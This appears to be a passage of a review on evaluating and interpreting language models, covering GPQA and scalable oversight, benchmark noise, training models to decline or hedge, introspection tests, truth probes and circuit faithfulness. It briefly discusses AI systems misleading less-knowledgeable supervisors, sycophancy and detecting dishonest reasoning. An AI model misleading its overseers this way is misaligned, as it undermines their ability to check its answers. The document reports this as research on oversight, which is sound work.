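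These ratios do not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the scenarios are meant to be difficult and one problem under any of five headings makes an episode risky. When experts reviewed 100 episodes, the automatic judge was about 90% accurate, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. GPT-4o's three roles are another concern, since a model may share blind spots with its own copies, and automatic judges have known biases, such as favoring long answers. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as user and judge gave similar overall trends. The agents are now old, and the method is likely to be useful for longer than the scores.

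### Questions for supervisors who know less

Experts could check the judge in HAICOSYSTEM because they could tell risky actions from safe ones. Supervision is much harder when a model knows more than the people checking it. To study that situation, researchers need questions with known answers that capable people can't work out or look up. Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, for this purpose. They posted it in 2023 and presented it at COLM in 2024.

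People with a doctorate in the subject, or studying for one, wrote the questions. A second expert answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Then three non-experts tried it. They were experts in other fields, so a physicist might get a question on organic chemistry. They could use the web freely, but not AI assistants, and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong.

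Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they recognised afterwards. Non-experts managed 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The best GPT-4 result at the time was 39%. The gap between experts and non-experts makes the questions useful for studying supervision. An AI system that brings non-experts close to the experts' score is helping them find the truth, while one that makes them more confident but no more accurate is misleading them.

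Developers now mostly use GPQA to measure how much a model knows. They usually report results on its "diamond" subset, 198 questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on it in November 2025. At that level, the subset can no longer distinguish the best models, and a few of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. GPQA's original purpose has become more relevant, because a typical supervisor knows less than the model on questions like these.

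### When the format hides the ability

In GPQA, a model chooses from four answers, which is easier than producing one. Hu and Frank, in their award-winning paper on task demands, measured how much such differences in format matter and whether they matter more for weaker models. They tested 13 open models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, each in an easier and a harder format.

In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The quick answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the harder format, the model has to write the answer. In the easier one, the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, and it succeeds if the correct one is higher. They used the same two formats for number patterns. For grammar, they ask the model which of two sentences is more correct in the harder format, and compare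 the probabilities of the sentences themselves in the easier one. They used a similar pair of formats for predicting the last word of a passage.

For the tasks scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank define the "demand gap" as a difference in log odds:

gap = log(p_easy / (1 − p_easy)) − log(p_hard / (1 − p_hard))

Here p is the share of correct answers in each format. A model that scored 60% in the easier format and 20% in the harder one would have a gap of about 1.8. The gap generally shrank as models got larger, and the relationship was statistically significant in every area except trick problems like the one about the coat. The gap also depended on training. In copies of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo saved during training, ability on number patterns and word prediction appeared earlier with the easier format than with the harder one. A skill that seems to appear suddenly at a certain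 size may therefore already exist in smaller models, in a form that the test can't detect.

The easier format can also overstate a model's ability. On the trick problems, small models rated the correct answer slightly more likely than the intuitive one, but their most likely answer was usually neither, so it's hard to say they solved the problem. The Pythia family, whose models had much less training data, was an exception, with a gap that stayed roughly flat. All 13 models were base models, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, so the gap may be smaller in products that people use today.

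### How much of a score is luck

Two runs of the same model on the same test can also give different scores. A model normally draws its tokens at random, and a number called the seed determines the draws. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use to test reasoning. The 2024 exam has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The scores of nine small models on this and similar tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds.

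Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are, also changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed them by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two popular testing programs. One model scored 26.6% with both, but another scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other.

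They recommend running a small exam with at least ten seeds and reporting the standard deviation next to the average. They re-tested published models this way, including several that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning from a small version of DeepSeek's R1. The starting model averaged 28.7% on the 2024 exam, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Open-RS2, one of the models trained from it, averaged 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.7. Averaging ten runs divides the uncertainty by √10, leaving about 1.5 points for the first model and 2.4 for the second. The uncertainty of the difference is √(1.5² + 2.4²), or about 2.9 points, which is more than the 2.6-point improvement. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15%. DeepScaleR, also trained from the starting model, averaged 37.0%, and its 8.3-point improvement is very unlikely to be due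 to chance.

The re-test also included Oat-Zero, the model that Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, their correction to the length bias in GRPO. They had reported 43.3% on the 2024 exam for the 7-billion-parameter version, from a single run. Hochlehnert and colleagues got an average of 28.0%, which was still higher than the 20.7% scored by the model it was trained from. On the 2025 exam the two models scored almost the same, at 8.8% and 8.7%. The originally reported score was therefore a poor measure of what the training had achieved, but the re-test doesn't undermine the argument about length, which rests on the formula and on separate experiments.

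Running more seeds averages out the luck in sampling a model's answers, but not the luck of which 30 questions are on the exam, or the advantage a developer gains by trying many training recipes and keeping the one that scores best on it. A new exam is a better check on both. Most of the models trained with reinforcement learning lost much of their advantage on the 2025 exam, while models trained on worked solutions from stronger models generally kept theirs. DeepScaleR was an exception among the reinforcement learning models, and still led its starting model by 8 points.

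## Honesty, hallucination and what happens inside models

Tests like GPQA and AIME give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so a model's score can't fall if it guesses. But a confident wrong answer can mislead users. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, used a training method that ranks correct answers first, declining to answer second and wrong answers last.

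### Learning when to decline

To apply this ranking, a developer has to know which questions the model can answer. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer each arithmetic question several times. They turned the results into preference pairs:

- If every answer was right, the pair favoured answering over declining.
- If only some were right, it favoured a right answer over a wrong one.
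- If none were right, it favoured declining over a wrong answer.

For school word problems (GSM8K), the researchers used the consistency of the model's answers instead of the correct answers. If more than half of its attempts at a problem gave the same answer, the pair favoured answering, and otherwise it favoured declining. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used it in ordinary RLHF. They trained and tested separately on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

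| Test | Stage | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Before | 36.1% | 4.5% | 59.4% |
| Arithmetic | After | 31.9% | 56.2% | 11.9% |
| Word problems | Before | 24.6% | 1.6% | 73.8% |
| Word problems | After | 17.0% | 42.6% | 40.4% |
| TriviaQA | Before | 58.9% | 2.3% | 38.8% |
| TriviaQA | After | 50.1% | 31.8% | 18.1% |

Declining at random would also reduce wrong answers, without changing the share of attempted answers that are right. In arithmetic that share rose from 38% to 73%, so the model was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. On word problems the share only rose from 25% to 30%, and the model lost almost a third of its correct answers.

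Fine-tuning directly on the preferred responses worked better for arithmetic, partly because the model also learned to solve more of the problems. But the fine-tuned model declined about 80% of the word problems. Training with the reward model seems to have taught something more general, though perhaps not self-knowledge. After this training, the model declined fewer additions and subtractions and more multiplications and divisions. It could have learned that pattern just by associating certain kinds of question with wrong answers.

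### Rewarding the group

*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to teach a model to hedge, or mark a guess as uncertain, without telling it when to do so. Three copies of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answer a question together. One copy, the asker, has no tools and passes the question to the other two, the helpers. One helper can search Wikipedia, and the other can search PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Each helper decides whether to search, then replies with either an answer or a hedged guess. The asker sees both replies, but not which helper sent which, and chooses a final answer.

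One example question is where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One helper searches, finds an ironworks near Nancy and gives it as an answer. The other helper has no useful tool and offers Australia as a hedged guess, so the asker chooses the ironworks. If the second helper had stated its guess as an answer, the asker might have picked Australia and the whole group would have lost.

The only reward is a group reward, equal to the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one, minus a small penalty for each search. A simplified two-helper game shows why this can encourage honest hedging. Suppose that on one question, searching gives the first helper an 80% chance of being right and the second a 30% chance, while a guess from memory has a 25% chance. Both helpers get 1 if the final answer is right, and a helper that searches loses 0.1. If both search, the asker picks at random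 between two confident answers, and each helper's expected reward is 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. If the second helper guesses and hedges instead, the asker takes the first helper's answer, and the expected rewards rise to 0.7 for the first helper and 0.8 for the second. Neither can do better by changing its choice alone, and no other pair of choices is stable in this way.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran each question 32 times and grouped the runs by their sequence of actions. They picked the sequence with the highest average reward, then trained the model on the best run that followed it. Averaging makes it less likely that one lucky guess will teach the model to guess. After three rounds of training, they tested the model alone with one search tool. The table gives the word-overlap score (F1, out of 100) and how often the model searched.

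| Method | PopQA, Wikipedia | PopQA, PubMed | EntityQuestions, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 33.8 (99.5%) | 11.2 (97.7%) | 52.1 (99.4%) |
| Group training | 32.1 (48.0%) | 23.5 (19.1%) | 43.4 (36.2%) |
| Direct training on when to answer or hedge | 29.3 (18.8%) | 24.3 (3.9%) | 37.3 (13.1%) |

PopQA consists of general knowledge questions, for which PubMed is the wrong source. The untrained model searched PubMed anyway and did badly. Group training roughly halved the number of Wikipedia searches with little loss of accuracy. Constant searching helped the untrained model on EntityQuestions, which covers obscure subjects and was not used in training.

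Group training also improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, almost as much as training the model directly to answer when right and hedge when wrong. Much of this improvement disappeared when the asker could see which helper sent each reply. The asker could then learn to trust the Wikipedia helper on general knowledge and ignore the hedges. This is good evidence that the need to inform an anonymous partner produced the honest hedging. The effect has only been shown for one model and short factual questions, and the reward still requires someone to know the correct answer.

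### Asking a model about itself

A model could learn to hedge without any ability to examine its own state. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for that ability in 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature and measured its preference in two ways:

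direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated = log P("1") − log P("2"), after a question such as which sentence is better English

Song and colleagues averaged the stated preference over both orders of the sentences. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match another model's. But this could also happen because the other model was trained differently, so they included very similar models, such as copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. An introspective model should predict itself better than it predicts one of these similar models.

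None of the models showed this advantage. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Once the researchers accounted for similarity between models, a model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched another model's. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences with no right answer. The models generally did well on the grammar questions, so misunderstanding the prompts can't fully explain these results. Their answers reflect knowledge of English but apparently no special knowledge of themselves.

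In *Looking Inward*, by contrast, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues point out that those comparisons did not control for how similar the models were. Even in the *Looking Inward* experiments, models had no advantage in predicting their own long responses or whether a hint would sway their answers.

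Later work has found some introspection of a different kind. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. General knowledge does not easily explain this, since nothing in the text revealed the concept. But the ability is too unreliable to be a good basis for trusting a model's reports about itself.

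### A direction for truth

Researchers can also look for signs of truth in the activations themselves. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models using simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They recorded activations at the end of each statement and built a probe from the difference between two averages:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

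Here μ_true and μ_false are the average activations for true and false statements, and x is the activation minus the overall average. The function σ, also used in DPO, turns any number into a probability.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers. Two true statements have activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two false ones have (0, 1) and (2, 3). The averages are (3, 2) for the true statements and (1, 2) for the false ones, so the difference is θ = (2, 0). Subtracting the overall average, (2, 2), turns the true statement at (4, 3) into (2, 1). Its score is 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4, and σ(4) is about 0.98. But the true statement at (2, 1) and the false one at (2, 3) both get 0.5, because something other than truth, such as topic, moves both numbers in the activation together.

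Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, would choose the direction (1, −1), which separates all four statements perfectly by using the second number to cancel out the effect of topic. But θ is better for changing a statement's truth value. Adding (2, 0) to the false statements at (0, 1) and (2, 3) gives (2, 1) and (4, 3), which are the activations of the true statements. Marks and Tegmark also use a version of the probe that corrects for this kind of interference when the test statements resemble the training ones.

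Probes trained on one subject often worked on another. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. It helped to train on both statements and their opposites, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". Without the opposites, a probe can learn a feature that correlates with truth in only one kind of sentence. For instance, a probe that detects how closely Paris and France are associated could classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

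Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models use this direction by adding θ to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and subtracting it from those of true ones. They then compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence it has for true ones, or treated true statements as false with the same confidence it has for false ones.

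| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

### Whether the probe tracks truth

Marks and Tegmark made the direction in the last row from text with likely or unlikely endings, not from true and false statements, yet it still changed many verdicts. This may be because truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated for the Spanish statements. Among negated statements, however, the false ones are often more probable, and there the probes trained on likely text did worse than chance. The probes trained on true and false statements had therefore detected more than probability.

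Other features are harder to rule out. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that some earlier truth probes failed on sentences containing "not", and argued that a probe might detect what people commonly believe rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish the two. A better test would use statements that most people get wrong but the model gets right.

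Context can also distort a probe's results. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, probed statements such as "The children are wet" with and without a premise in front of them, such as "Four children are playing in some water". With one of their probes on a set of science questions, the average probability of a statement was 50% on its own, 92% after premises that supported it and 10% after premises that contradicted it. But for probes trained without premises, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often moved the result about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

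Schouten and colleagues also found that shifting a premise's activations away from truth lowered the probe's truth scores for the statements that premise supported, by up to about ten percentage points. The models therefore seem to use these directions when they draw inferences.

Models may represent truth because doing so helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so representing whether the earlier text was true helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false. In real training text, though, a widely shared mistake would probably look much like a fact, so this explanation doesn't settle whether models represent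 truth or common belief.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

A probe can locate information in a model but doesn't show how the model computes it. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a task. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and feed-forward blocks, which process it. The edges are the connections between nodes. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 32,491 edges.

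Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used pairs of inputs that call for different outputs. After "The keys on the cabinet" the verb should be "are", and after "The key on the cabinet" it should be "is". To test a circuit, they ran the model on the first input but gave every edge outside the circuit its activation from the second. If the model still prefers "are" as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful:

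faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score on the task, and b and b′ are the whole model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

The direct way to find a circuit is to swap edges one at a time, which takes tens of thousands of runs even for this small model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each edge's activation by the slope of the loss on the original input. This fails when the loss is flat around the original activation. Suppose the loss is 0 when an activation is above 1, and rises steadily to 1 as the activation falls from 1 to 0. A swap that changes the activation from 2 to 0 raises the loss by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

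Hanna and colleagues average the slope over five blends of the two inputs. In the example, these might put the activation at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives 0.8, much closer to the real effect. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, while the new method avoided this failure. But on a task about people's names, the new method's circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from direct swapping passed 0.8.

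Hanna and colleagues show that judging a new circuit by its overlap with a known one, as earlier studies often did, can mislead. They compared a circuit for naming categories (diamonds are gems) with one for naming the country of a capital city. The circuits shared 58% of their combined nodes, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't reveal such a difference. It also counts every part equally, although losing one essential edge can disable a circuit.

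Faithfulness scores can depend heavily on how they are measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". When Miller and colleagues replaced individual edges rather than whole nodes, which matched the original hypothesis better, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.

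The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentages are calculated. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. On the real circuit, results for individual prompts varied so widely that a good average hid many failures.

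Miller and colleagues don't think there is always one correct test. Replacing activations with zeros removes all the information they carry, including that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the identity of the name. The correct circuit therefore depends on the test, and a faithfulness score means little unless the researchers say exactly what they removed.

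Models may also use more than one mechanism for what looks like a single ability. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) found that models copy text in two ways. Some attention heads copy token by token, which is essential for nonsense strings, while others copy whole words by meaning and also help with translation. When the token-copying heads were disabled, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

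### Moving a steering vector to another model

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour without a full account of the circuit behind it. Moving one to another model is difficult because models of different sizes have activations of different lengths. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, got around this using the vectors with which each model scores possible next tokens. Models in the same family have the same list of tokens, so the researchers could match 100,000 of these vectors across two models and fit a matrix A that converts one set into the other. They then applied A to a steering vector v from the first model and added the result to the second:

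new activation = old activation + α × A × v

The number α sets the strength. Vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters usually affected the 8-billion-parameter model in much the same way as its own vectors did. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure behaviours including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The answers may not predict what a model does in open conversation. The researchers transferred vectors only within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. The method may work less well in Google's Gemma 2 family, where the token vectors of different models were less alike.

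### Interpretability in late 2026

Some leading teams now focus on practical uses of interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes his team's move toward safety problems in current models, using tasks that let researchers measure whether a method helps. Anthropic increasingly applies its methods to real models, and has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. The company says such techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Older methods remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) include new work on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features.
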